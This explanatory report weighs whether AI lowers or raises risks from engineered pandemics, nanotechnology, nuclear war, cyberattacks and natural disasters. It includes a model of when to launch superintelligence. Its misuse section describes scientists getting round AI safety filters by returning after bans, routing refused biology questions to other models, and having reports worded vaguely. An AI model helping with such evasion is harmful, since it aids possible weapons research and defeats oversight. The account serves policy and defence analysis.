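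Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The AI models often did even better on their own, which suggests that the novices were not using them as well as they could and that uplift could grow as people learn. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study was small, everyone knew which condition they were in, and a few participants found some of the questions online, but these flaws seem unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

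Results in a real laboratory were very different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models available in summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants attempted five tasks that together model how scientists produce a virus from its genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques.

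Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Among AI users, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical significance. AI users also got further on average before failing. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

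Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not have reliably detected a moderate effect from AI. It is still strong evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn novices into competent virologists. Participants' reports help to explain the result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because it's easier to copy a hand movement than to follow a description of one. The models also often recommended the wrong materials, which better models can correct more easily than the difficulty of describing hand movements.

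One of the people who ran the trial wrote for METR that it was meant to find out whether AI's high test scores translated into real uplift for novices. In mid-2025 they mostly didn't. But models have improved a great deal since, and no public trial of this size has repeated the experiment. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites newer work in which current models could accurately guide a user through recreating a known live virus. The user would still have to do the work by hand, but accurate guidance removes one of the obstacles that Hong and colleagues found.

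Developers' own tests don't fill the gap. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. An expert graded the plans against 14 requirements, but nobody tested them in a laboratory, and the sample was too small for a statistically significant result. Reflection compared Beam with another company's model, Kimi K3, rather than with the internet. This is a reasonable way to test whether releasing Beam would increase the risk, but if every developer uses it, each release can look harmless while the total help available to attackers keeps growing.

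Designing a new virus is harder than copying a known one. An article in War on the Rocks, citing a March 2025 report from the US National Academies, concludes that AI design tools cannot yet create a pandemic-capable pathogen from scratch. A 2025 judgement about AI is already old, but NTI's more recent finding about viral mutations is consistent with it, and NTI's experts saw steady refinement in the latest period rather than a fundamental shift.

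### What Anthropic found on its own platform

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which people used its models for biological research that could support weapons development. The company believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. Uplift trials usually study novices, but the people in these cases were working scientists, several of them with access to serious laboratories.

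The most worrying case began in May 2026, when a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, to be carried out by a military institute, would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity better. The request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform later used more permissive models from other companies for the biology questions that Claude would refuse.

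Another researcher spent weeks using Claude to plan work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models limited this person to the weakest ones, and the company judged that the help was mostly clerical. The filters did not stop a customer of a different reseller, who had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on viruses from the smallpox family in about an hour. The stated aim was to weaken the virus, which is a normal step towards a vaccine. The same knowledge could help someone make a virus stronger. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins, mostly with medical goals. In one of them, the researcher told Claude to describe the substances vaguely in official progress reports.

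Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and it treats the cases as evidence of state-linked research with possible military uses, not of an imminent threat. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. A search of 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

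Even so, the cases show a gap in the trials. Nobody has published a large controlled study of how much AI speeds up skilled teams. A novice's poor lab skills offer some protection, but a professional virologist doesn't have that limitation. Drafting a full grant application in an hour suggests that AI could considerably speed up at least the desk work.

### Whether attack grows faster than defence

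Many people who study biosecurity think attackers already have the advantage. A 2025 RAND report by Casey Aveggio and colleagues, discussed in the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, reached this conclusion. AI might widen the gap. An attacker can get a new model the day it comes out, while defenders need years to build vaccine factories and monitoring stations and to install building ventilation. A virus also copies itself without further work by whoever released it, but defenders have to manufacture every dose and every mask. If AI speeds up the thinking on both sides equally, attackers gain more because they have less left to build.

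Attackers have to work with physical materials too, which limits this argument. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial failed at the lab work with or without AI, so for now the argument is weak for lone amateurs. It is considerably stronger for a trained team with its own laboratory, which needs to succeed only once and in one place. Automated laboratories could eventually give less skilled people the same advantage, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists AI-run laboratories among its concerns.

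Defenders can also start building before an attack. Physical defences take time to build, but much of the work is ordinary engineering that governments already know how to pay for. Whether attackers keep their lead may therefore depend more on budgets over the next few years than on which side has the better AI.

One reply to the argument is layered defence. RAND's August 2026 report, as Axios describes it, recommends nine measures, from restricting dangerous information and materials to detecting and deterring misuse. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but the novelty of a pathogen unlike anything in nature might defeat DNA screening and also make detection and vaccine design harder. This is a strong argument for masks and clean air, which work without anyone having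 to recognise the pathogen.

Another approach is to give only vetted users access to the most powerful biological tools. OpenAI does this with GPT-Rosalind and Google with restricted releases, and Anthropic has withheld protein design and some other research abilities from general users of its most capable model. Anthropic concluded from its misuse cases that vetted access is the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities, because a filter can't determine a scientist's intentions from a technical question. The companies disagree somewhat about how urgent this is. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* quotes a Google DeepMind vice president as saying in July that the company's models had not reached its critical threshold, while Anthropic said it could no longer be certain that its own models were safe without stronger protections.

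Vetting has two weaknesses. First, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense points out that people can download open models, modify them and run them without any company's oversight, so restrictions on the best closed models mainly delay misuse until open ones catch up. Second, the scientists in Anthropic's cases had the backing of real institutions. A scheme that checks only whether an applicant is a genuine researcher would have admitted many of them, so it would also have to judge the institution and the purpose of the work. Stricter vetting would also keep good tools from honest scientists, including some trying to develop vaccines. Guerra suggests limiting access to the biological data most open to misuse and leaving the rest public.

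The Belfer Center proposes what it calls deterrence by resilience. A country that can detect an attack quickly, trace it and limit the damage gives an attacker less reason to try. Tracing matters most against states, which have something to lose, and the Center's report recommends building a permanent US capability to determine where an outbreak came from and whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. Deterrence can't prevent a laboratory accident, and it won't discourage someone who wants as many deaths as possible and doesn't expect to survive. The monitoring stations, factories and stockpiles built for resilience would still save lives in both cases.

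## What can AI do about nanotechnology, nuclear war, cyberattack and natural disasters?

In the 1980s, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines that might copy themselves, as viruses do, but would be built from scratch and made of much tougher material than protein. Molecular nanotechnology now gets less attention than engineered pandemics, but it strongly influenced early thinking about AI as a protection, partly because it seemed that only another very advanced technology could stop it.

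### Molecular nanotechnology

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. A chemist, for example, mixes ingredients and relies on random collisions to bring the right molecules together. Drexler proposed tiny mechanical arms, called assemblers, that would hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right place and press it against a workpiece until it bonded. Billions of these steps under computer control would produce an object with nearly every atom where the designer wanted it. Ribosomes in living cells already do something similar when they build proteins by joining amino acids one at a time in the order a gene specifies. Drexler's machines would work with stiffer materials, such as diamond.

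One arm of that size would take far too long to build anything visible, so the plan depends on machines that build more machines. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology expected in *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* that a tabletop factory could duplicate itself in an hour. At that rate, one factory would become about 17 million in a day if someone kept supplying material and power. The Center also expected failure rates below one in a quadrillion operations, but nobody has built any of these machines, so both figures are projections.

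The fear of self-copying machines comes from the same arithmetic. If a microscopic machine fed on natural materials and copied itself every 1,000 seconds, it would have about 69 billion descendants after ten hours. Drexler described this hazard in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. It became known as "grey goo", after the mass of replicators that might be left once they had consumed everything else.

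Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, later complained that talk of runaway replicators had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from serious matters such as strategic competition. He and Chris Phoenix, the Center's director of research, had just published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, and that systems without them would be simpler and more efficient. A replicator in the wild would have to find and purify its own raw materials, extract energy from them, and carry complete instructions for building itself. A factory bolted to a table can get purified chemicals, electricity and instructions from outside, and it stops when someone cuts them off. Phoenix concluded that runaway replication could only result from deliberate and difficult engineering.

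This makes an accident much less likely but does little to prevent deliberate abuse. Phoenix and Drexler themselves considered such abuse the serious concern, and the Center still called grey goo possible, though unlikely. Factories that double every hour would be dangerous even without grey goo, because a country that had them first could build an overwhelming stock of ordinary weapons before its rivals reacted.

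Drexler proposed defending against hostile replicators by building "active shields" before anyone could attack. These would be defensive machines spread through the environment that recognise and destroy dangerous ones, much as an immune system does. If the attacking machines double in number every 1,000 seconds, they multiply a thousandfold in under three hours. A shield would therefore have to be almost everywhere in advance and act without waiting for human approval, and it would also give whoever controlled it a formidable weapon.

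Yudkowsky (2001), in *Re: Active shields*, an email to an online discussion, argued that a successful shield would leave the larger problem unsolved, because humanity must at some point deal with intelligence greater than its own and a shield cannot build a friendly AI. If nanotechnology comes first, he argued, people face two risks in a row. If superintelligence comes first and is benevolent, it can take care of nanotechnology, so people face only the risk from superintelligence. When his correspondent, John Marlow, said it was not a bright idea to create something smarter than people and give it all the weapons, Yudkowsky replied that giving them to a human was a worse one.

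The objection is a good argument against treating shields as a complete solution, but facing fewer risks can still mean facing more total risk. Two independent risks of 5% combine to just under 10%, which is better than a single risk of 20%. In his email, Yudkowsky doesn't estimate the size of the risks, and he assumes that superintelligence will arrive whatever people do. Whether AI should come before nanotechnology depends on how large the risks are and whether that assumption is true.

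Some of the necessary tools already exist. Since 2006, researchers have been able to fold a long strand of DNA into chosen shapes, including boxes with lids, by adding about 200 short strands that pin it in place. Other teams have built DNA "walkers" that step along a track. Physicists have been able to push single atoms around on a cold metal surface since 1989. Protein design has advanced furthest, mainly because of AI. But nobody has demonstrated a programmable machine that builds rigid objects atom by atom, let alone one that could build a copy of itself.

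AI design tools bring molecular nanotechnology somewhat closer. Drexler suggested in 1981 that engineered proteins could serve as the first generation of molecular tools, which people would use to build stiffer ones. At the time nobody could reliably design a protein to fold into a chosen shape, and AI has largely removed that obstacle. The later steps look harder. Most proteins are flexible and work in water, whereas placing carbon atoms on a diamond surface takes highly reactive tools that water would ruin. Protein models also learned from a huge collection of natural proteins, and no such collection exists for machines that haven't been built. AI could work from simulated physics instead, but someone would still have to make the parts and check whether the simulations were right. A far more capable AI might get through these steps quickly, as Yudkowsky imagined in his 2008 scenario of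 proteins ordered from labs and delivered by courier, but there is no evidence yet of how quickly.

### Nuclear war

Nuclear weapons are already dangerous, and the risk from them builds up every year that the arsenals exist. AI might reduce this risk by making arms-control agreements easier to check and by giving leaders better information in a crisis. It might also increase the risk by exposing weapons that countries rely on keeping hidden or by leaving leaders less time to think.

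Countries clearly need better ways to check each other's nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian long-range nuclear forces, allowed each country up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. Without inspectors, each country has to rely mostly on what it can observe from outside.

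AI is well suited to observing weapons programs from the outside. In 2021 independent analysts found more than a hundred missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert by searching commercial satellite images. They needed patience and a good guess about where to look, but an AI could compare every new image of the planet with the previous one and combine the images with shipping records and other public data. However, a picture of a silo doesn't show whether there is a missile inside or how many warheads the missile carries. Under New START, inspectors answered such questions by visiting the sites. AI can do some of the analysts' work, but it can't replace those visits, which ended for reasons other than a shortage of analysts.

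The case for using AI in a crisis usually starts from false alarms. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. An AI system that compared data from all the sensors and accounted for how each one tends to fail might reach the right answer faster and more reliably.

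Better warning systems have the same limit as the screening of laboratory orders, though, because real attacks are so rare. In an invented example, the chance of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99% of attacks but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the attack is real is only about 1%. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, the chance would rise to about 9%, so more than nine alarms in ten would still be false. The improvement could even backfire, because an officer who hears fewer false alarms has more reason to believe the next one, and may believe it much more than the arithmetic supports. It helped that Petrov distrusted his system, which was new.

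A country that knows it can retaliate after any attack has little reason to fire first. Some countries ensure they can retaliate by keeping missiles on submarines or mobile trucks. AI could weaken nuclear deterrence by making both easier to find. It could do this by picking out faint signals in enormous amounts of sonar, radar and satellite data.

Suppose a country keeps four missile submarines at sea, and a rival can locate and destroy each one with some probability, independently of the others. If that probability is 10%, the chance of destroying all four is 1 in 10,000. At 50% it is about 6%, and at 90% it is about 66%. Better detection therefore barely affects the country's ability to retaliate at first, but later improvements reduce it a great deal. In practice the chances would not be independent, since a method that found one submarine would probably find the rest, so a sudden change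 is more likely than this calculation suggests.

Even if no submarine is destroyed, a government that believes AI has made its nuclear forces visible might build more weapons or plan to launch as soon as it gets a warning. Both responses increase the risk of a war that nobody intended. Submarines may still stay hidden for some time, because seawater absorbs most signals and analysis can't recover what the sensors never picked up. AI could also help the side hiding them choose routes and deploy decoys. Missile trucks on land look considerably more exposed.

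A nuclear missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine could take much less, so a leader might have only a few minutes to decide how to respond. All else equal, an AI that did the analysis in seconds would leave more of those minutes for thought. But rivals who expected faster responses might speed up their own plans, which would eliminate the time saved.

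In November 2024 the US and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is worth having, and each country gives up little by making it. But it covers only the launch decision, not the warnings and analysis that lead up to it. If a president had four minutes to decide and only an AI-written summary to go on, the president would formally make the decision, but it's hard to say how much the president's own judgment would affect it.

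There is little evidence on whether AI makes nuclear war more or less likely, because nobody can run a trial of nuclear war and governments don't publish how well they can find each other's submarines. But as long as relations between countries are bad, the dangerous uses of AI are likely to advance faster than the helpful ones. A country can improve its submarine-hunting or speed up its launch procedures on its own, while checking a treaty requires at least two countries to agree on one.

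### Cyberattack

A cyberattack is unlikely to cause human extinction by itself. *Extinction of the human species* (2025) notes that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce. Software failures could contribute by shutting down power grids or interfering with the command of nuclear forces. Cybersecurity is also where people can best observe what happens when AI helps both attackers and defenders, and there were many examples in October and November 2026.

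An estimated 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a memory flaw in PHP's source code while auditing it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had paid for the audit. Weeks later a team at Google's security company Wiz, using models from Google and OpenAI, independently found that flaw and another. Either flaw could let a stranger run code on almost any server using PHP, without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes how PHP's developers released emergency fixes on October 21, after two frantic days. The EU's and Britain's cyber agencies had advised organisations to take systems offline, and websites went offline before the fixes were ready.

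OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch internet-scale flaws before criminals do. Calif gave a more measured and informative account, saying that it had used only generally available models and no special tooling, and that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model. Attackers can use the same models, and if two teams found the same flaws within weeks of each other, a third could have found them without telling anyone. But an attacker without Calif's expertise might not have found them.

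Attackers first tried to exploit the PHP bug on October 17, four days before the fixes came out (Arghire 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Attempts multiplied soon after the fixes, as often happens, because anyone can compare the old code with the new and see what was wrong. The attempts seemed to fail for the first few days. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026, *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*) that none had succeeded by October 23, and that most of the published attack code worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

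Less than a week after that reassurance, on October 28, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had hit targets in four countries, compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network with ties to the US government. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* fairly summarizes the situation in late October. By December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted to this and other flaws found by AI. The small number of known breaches doesn't settle that question, because one would expect few breaches either if the flaws were hard to exploit or if the emergency response worked.

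After defenders find a flaw, every affected server still needs to be updated. Arghire notes that many servers run outdated versions of PHP. If ten million servers were vulnerable and owners fixed half of the remaining ones each week, about 39,000 would still be open to attack after eight weeks. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but it has done much less to help owners who don't know their servers need fixing.

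Hurried updates can also cause outages. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) reports that work on the PHP flaws led to some limited outages and delays. In the most striking case, the US National Security Agency's internal network for classified information went offline on November 17. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed PHP patching, after which some systems did "not come back up" as expected. The agency mentioned only scheduled routine maintenance. Both explanations could be true, since most organisations install updates during maintenance.

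Other systems also failed that month. Microsoft's email went down on November 11, and two days later a network fault grounded flights across the US for more than four hours. The US government and the companies affected said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, as Grantham-Philips and colleagues report. Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer, and said AI was not responsible. The patching race probably accounts for only a small part of the month's disruption, but it was not over. On the same day as the agency's outage, US authorities urged organisations to fix a critical flaw in Java, another very widely used language. Calif had again used AI to find the flaw.

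Defenders who find and fix flaws one at a time are always in a hurry. The alternative is *formal verification*, which means proving that a program has no flaws of a given kind. Someone writes down precisely what the program must do or never do, then constructs a mathematical proof that it complies. A small, trusted program checks the proof line by line. Experts used to need years for each project, so almost nobody did it.

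Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude produced formal proofs for 123 open-source libraries, in collaboration with the company Theorem. The team began with existing "fuzz tests", which feed a program many semi-random inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test only covers the inputs it tries, so the team turned the tests into general statements that the program would finish normally on every input under 64 megabytes, and asked Claude to prove them. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million such inputs, far too many to test. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and patched some of them so that it could complete the proofs.

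The guarantees are narrower than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 specific ways into the code, for programs that do one thing at a time on a simplified model of Linux and a RISC-V chip. Most servers use other kinds of chip. The libraries could have bugs elsewhere, and a program that never crashes can still give a wrong answer or give access to the wrong person. Even so, the work took only a few weeks, and a guarantee against memory errors is valuable because the PHP flaws were errors of that general kind.

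Google DeepMind tried to prove a harder property on more common hardware. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used a team of AI agents to verify the code behind Signal, the encrypted messaging app, as it runs on the type of chip found in most phones. The proofs establish, among other things, that stealing a user's keys does not reveal earlier messages and that a conversation can become secure again after a break-in. The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines, but the checker verifies them, so nobody needs to read them. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines that define what "secure" means and how the chip behaves, which is a lot to get exactly right.

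The next mistakes are likely to be in the definitions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and how to model the program. A proof that a bank's software always carries out the instructions it receives is useless if the software was supposed to reject fraudulent ones. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that human judgement is still scarce. But they are right, and specifying good goals for an AI is a much harder version of the same problem.

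Verification changes the race between attackers and defenders. When both hunt for flaws, the attacker only has to find one that the defender missed. Once a proof rules out a whole class of flaws, the attacker has none of that class left to find. Anthropic thinks attackers might gain from AI in the short term, but expects it to favour defenders eventually, as fuzz testing did despite early worries that it would mostly help attackers. The events of October fit that forecast reasonably well. How long the short term lasts depends on how quickly companies replace old code, some of which has been running for decades.

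### Natural disasters

The risk of human extinction from natural causes is already very low. So although a superintelligence seems well suited to dealing with asteroids and supervolcanoes, these are the threats where it could reduce the risk least.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses how long humans have survived to put an upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction. This covers dangers nobody has thought of, which a list would miss. If the risk is a constant *μ* per year, the chance of surviving *t* years is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would be about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10%, so the true risk is probably lower than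 that too. Counting the two million years since the genus *Homo* appeared lowers the second limit tenfold, to 1 in 870,000 a year.

The strictest limit is the least secure, because a 10% chance is not negligible and several human species died out during those two million years, even though the genus survived. But the limit is consistent with other evidence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite estimates that an asteroid at least five kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in six million years, and that the largest volcanic events, which geologists have linked to mass extinctions, happen once every 20 to 30 million years. Smaller supervolcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years. The most severe of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found communities in South Africa that thrived before and after it.

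A more philosophical objection is that humanity's long survival proves nothing, because early humans might have faced terrible odds and been lucky, and nobody would be here to study the record if they had died out. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species might take to develop science. If the risk of extinction had been very high, the few species lucky enough to develop science would mostly have done so early, and so would have a much shorter history than humans do. In their simplest model, the bias changes the limits on the risk by less than a factor of two, however slowly science tends to develop. It becomes severe only in models which assume that developing science early is almost impossible, and they find it implausible to be so confident of that.

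At the upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year, the natural extinction risk over a century is about 0.01%. If building a superintelligence carried even a 1% chance of extinction, and it then removed every natural risk, it would take 8,700 years to offset the risk of building it. With the most cautious limit, 1 in 14,000 a year, it would take about 140 years. Both periods are probably too short, because the true natural risk may be well below these limits. Natural disasters are therefore a very weak reason to accept a 1% risk of extinction from AI.

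Much of the useful work doesn't need a superintelligence. Astronomers have already found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing into it. AI helps with smaller disasters. It already produces good weather forecasts with far less computing power than older methods, and an extra day's warning of a hurricane saves lives. Earlier warnings are a good reason to use AI, but they have almost no effect on the chance of extinction.

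The limits apply only to dangers that have stayed the same or declined, but modern life makes some natural events worse. Air travel can spread a disease that would once have stayed local, and a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that someone who puts the extinction risk from natural disease above 1 in 1,000 a year has to believe that modern conditions have multiplied that risk by at least 14, and perhaps by more than 870, which would make most of it man-made.

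The other qualification is that an existential catastrophe doesn't have to kill everyone. A permanent collapse of civilisation would also count, and the figure of 1 in 870,000 doesn't cover that. Civilisation has a much shorter record, so applying the same method to about 5,000 years of cities and writing gives a much weaker upper limit of about 1 in 2,200 a year. The true risk is presumably far smaller, as survivors would probably rebuild. The natural disaster that best fits this kind of catastrophe is a supervolcanic eruption that ruins several harvests in a row. AI might help to plan food supplies for it, though storing the food would matter more.

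### How the four compare

These risks differ enormously in size. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with Kennedy's estimate of the odds of war during the Cuban Missile Crisis. Even at his lower figure of one in three, if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year would have been about 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times their most cautious limit on all natural risks together, and more than 250 times their strictest limit. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only a supposition, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to reverse the comparison. Almost all of AI's protective benefit therefore has to come from reducing dangers that people create.

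Of these four risks, cyberattack is the only one where AI has measurably helped. It has found serious flaws before most attackers did, and it has proved properties of real software at a scale that was impractical a few years ago. But it has also helped attackers, and it has forced defenders to work in such a hurry that they occasionally take down their own systems. Defenders could plausibly gain the advantage eventually. The proofs are the best evidence for this, though they cover a tiny share of the code in use.

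AI currently looks more likely to raise the risk of nuclear war than to lower it, mostly because its dangerous uses don't require anyone else's cooperation. This judgement rests on reasoning about incentives, and a secret advance in detecting submarines or a new treaty could change it. For nanotechnology, there are arguments but little evidence. AI has made the first step of Drexler's route much easier, but nobody knows whether the remaining steps are slow or close to impossible. It is hard to design a defence against machines that don't exist, so for now it probably makes sense to watch for signs that someone is getting closer to building them.

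A country could reduce the risk of nuclear war without a treaty by using AI to verify the software in its own warning and command systems. This would remove some causes of false alarms and make the systems harder for a rival to break into. The country would benefit whatever its rivals did, and they would be safer too. However, verification would not rule out false alarms caused by conditions missing from the model used in the proof, such as sunlight reflecting off clouds.

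## Should advanced AI come before or after other dangerous technologies?

A well-directed superintelligence would be most useful if it existed before engineered viruses or molecular nanotechnology became serious threats. But building it sooner leaves people less time to make it safe. So the best order depends on how large each risk is and how quickly preparation reduces the risk from AI.

### The ordering argument

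Yudkowsky (2008) repeats a point from his 2001 email, that if we survive nanotechnology we will still have to face AI, and asks whether success with either technology would help with the other. He thinks a "Friendly AI", his name for an AI with reliably benevolent goals, should help considerably with nanotechnology, but he can't see how nanotechnology would make it easier to give an AI good goals. It might even make things worse, because molecular manufacturing could produce extremely powerful computers, and the more computing power people have, the less they need to understand about intelligence to build an AI. Other things being equal, he would much prefer Friendly AI to come first.

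The same reasoning applies to engineered pandemics. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes a scenario in which a philanthropist pays for reforms that make science more productive, and terrorists learn to build much deadlier viruses some years earlier as a result. AI companies are developing systems that could eventually stop such attacks, but the reforms don't speed up that work. The terrorists get the viruses before the defence exists, and many people die who would have lived if science had moved more slowly.

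But an AI built earlier is probably more dangerous, so other things are unlikely to be equal. The best-known estimates of the risks come from the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) uses them to compare AI with the other risks. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, and 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks together. These are one person's careful judgements, and nobody can check them against a record of past catastrophes. The figure for AI also assumes that people will work hard to make it safe.

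The estimates are still good enough to show what the ordering argument requires. Suppose engineered viruses carry a risk of 1 in 30, and AI would carry a 10% risk if it came after them. The chance of surviving both is 29/30 × 9/10, or 87%, so the total risk is 13%. If AI came first and then removed the danger from viruses, the only risk would be AI's own. This order is better as long as arriving earlier adds less than three percentage points to AI's 10% risk. McAleese guesses that each year of alignment research lowers the risk from AI by about one point. On that guess, bringing AI forward by more than three years would do more harm than good.

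McAleese would rather get the same order by slowing down the other technologies, which doesn't use up preparation time. Yudkowsky was less hopeful about slowing anything down. He argued that a small group can speed up a technology it likes, but slowing a dangerous one takes broad political support, and stopping it altogether usually takes a degree of unanimity he considered impossible.

It may already be settled that advanced AI will come before nanotechnology. Nobody has built a molecular assembler, while Lifland and colleagues expect AI to overtake the best human AI researchers in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows its development. The order of AI and biotechnology is less clear, because AI is speeding up biology and the two are to some extent arriving together.

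### A model of when to launch

Even if no one fully controls the order in which these technologies arrive, people may still be able to choose how long to wait before launching a superintelligence while other dangers accumulate. Bostrom credits a minimal model of this choice to Binder, who posted it online in 2021.

Let *d* be the yearly hazard from everything except AI, meaning the chance per year that some other danger destroys humanity. Let *P*(*t*) be the chance that AI destroys humanity if people launch it after *t* years. Safety research lowers this chance at a constant proportional rate *r*, so *P*(*t*) = *P*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−*rt*</sup>, where *P*<sub>0</sub> is the risk of launching today. If a successful launch removes every other danger, the chance of long-term survival is the chance of lasting until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well:

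*S*(*t*) = *e*<sup>−*dt*</sup>(1 − *P*(*t*))

Waiting a little longer has a benefit and a cost. The benefit is that the AI risk falls, at a rate of *rP*. The cost is that some other catastrophe might happen before a launch that would have gone well, and this costs survival at a rate of *d*(1 − *P*). Waiting is worthwhile as long as the benefit is larger, so the best moment to launch is when the two are equal. Setting *rP* = *d*(1 − *P*) and solving for *P* gives:

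*P* = *d*/(*d* + *r*)

Suppose that launching advanced AI today would carry a 20% risk of existential catastrophe, and that safety research reduces this risk by 5% of its remaining value each year. If other dangers add up to 0.1% a year, the chance of survival is highest if people wait about 46 years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 2%. Waiting that long raises the chance of survival from 80% to about 94%. If the other dangers are ten times larger, at 1% a year, the best wait is less than four years, until the AI risk has fallen to about 17%. This wait hardly matters, because it raises the chance of survival only from 80% to 80.3%.

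Ord's estimates of existential risk from everything except AI add up to roughly 9% over the century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.09% a year, close to the case with the long wait.

The true hazard could be very different. Clancy relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people debated long-term risks. About half were superforecasters, who have a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were subject specialists. The superforecasters' median probability that a genetically engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100 was 4%, and the specialists' was about 10%. The two groups disagreed much more about extinction, where Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk 140 times higher. In the model, a hazard of 0.001% a year would justify waiting 138 years, while one 140 times as large would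 justify about 40. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, but the tournament took place before most of the recent progress in AI for biology, so neither group's forecasts are very good evidence about the hazard now.

Someone unsure of the hazard can choose the wait that gives the best average chance of survival across the estimates. For someone who thinks hazards of 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, that wait is about 15 years. The chance of survival would then be 89% if the hazard is 0.1% and 78% if it is 1%.

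### If AI removes only some of the danger

Even an aligned superintelligence might leave some dangers in place, perhaps because governments refuse to cooperate. If it removes only a fraction *f* of the other risk, the rest continues whether people launch early or late and so doesn't affect the best time to launch. The formula therefore uses *fd* instead of *d*. With a hazard of 1% a year, setting *f* = 0.5 raises the best wait from under four years to about 16.

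If AI adds more danger than it removes, *f* is negative, the argument for launching fails, and every further year of delay improves the odds. This could happen even if the first superintelligence has good goals. Suppose it removes the whole 0.1% yearly hazard from other sources but keeps building successors, with a 0.2% chance each year that one goes disastrously wrong. The total yearly hazard is then twice what it would have been without AI, so *f* is −1.

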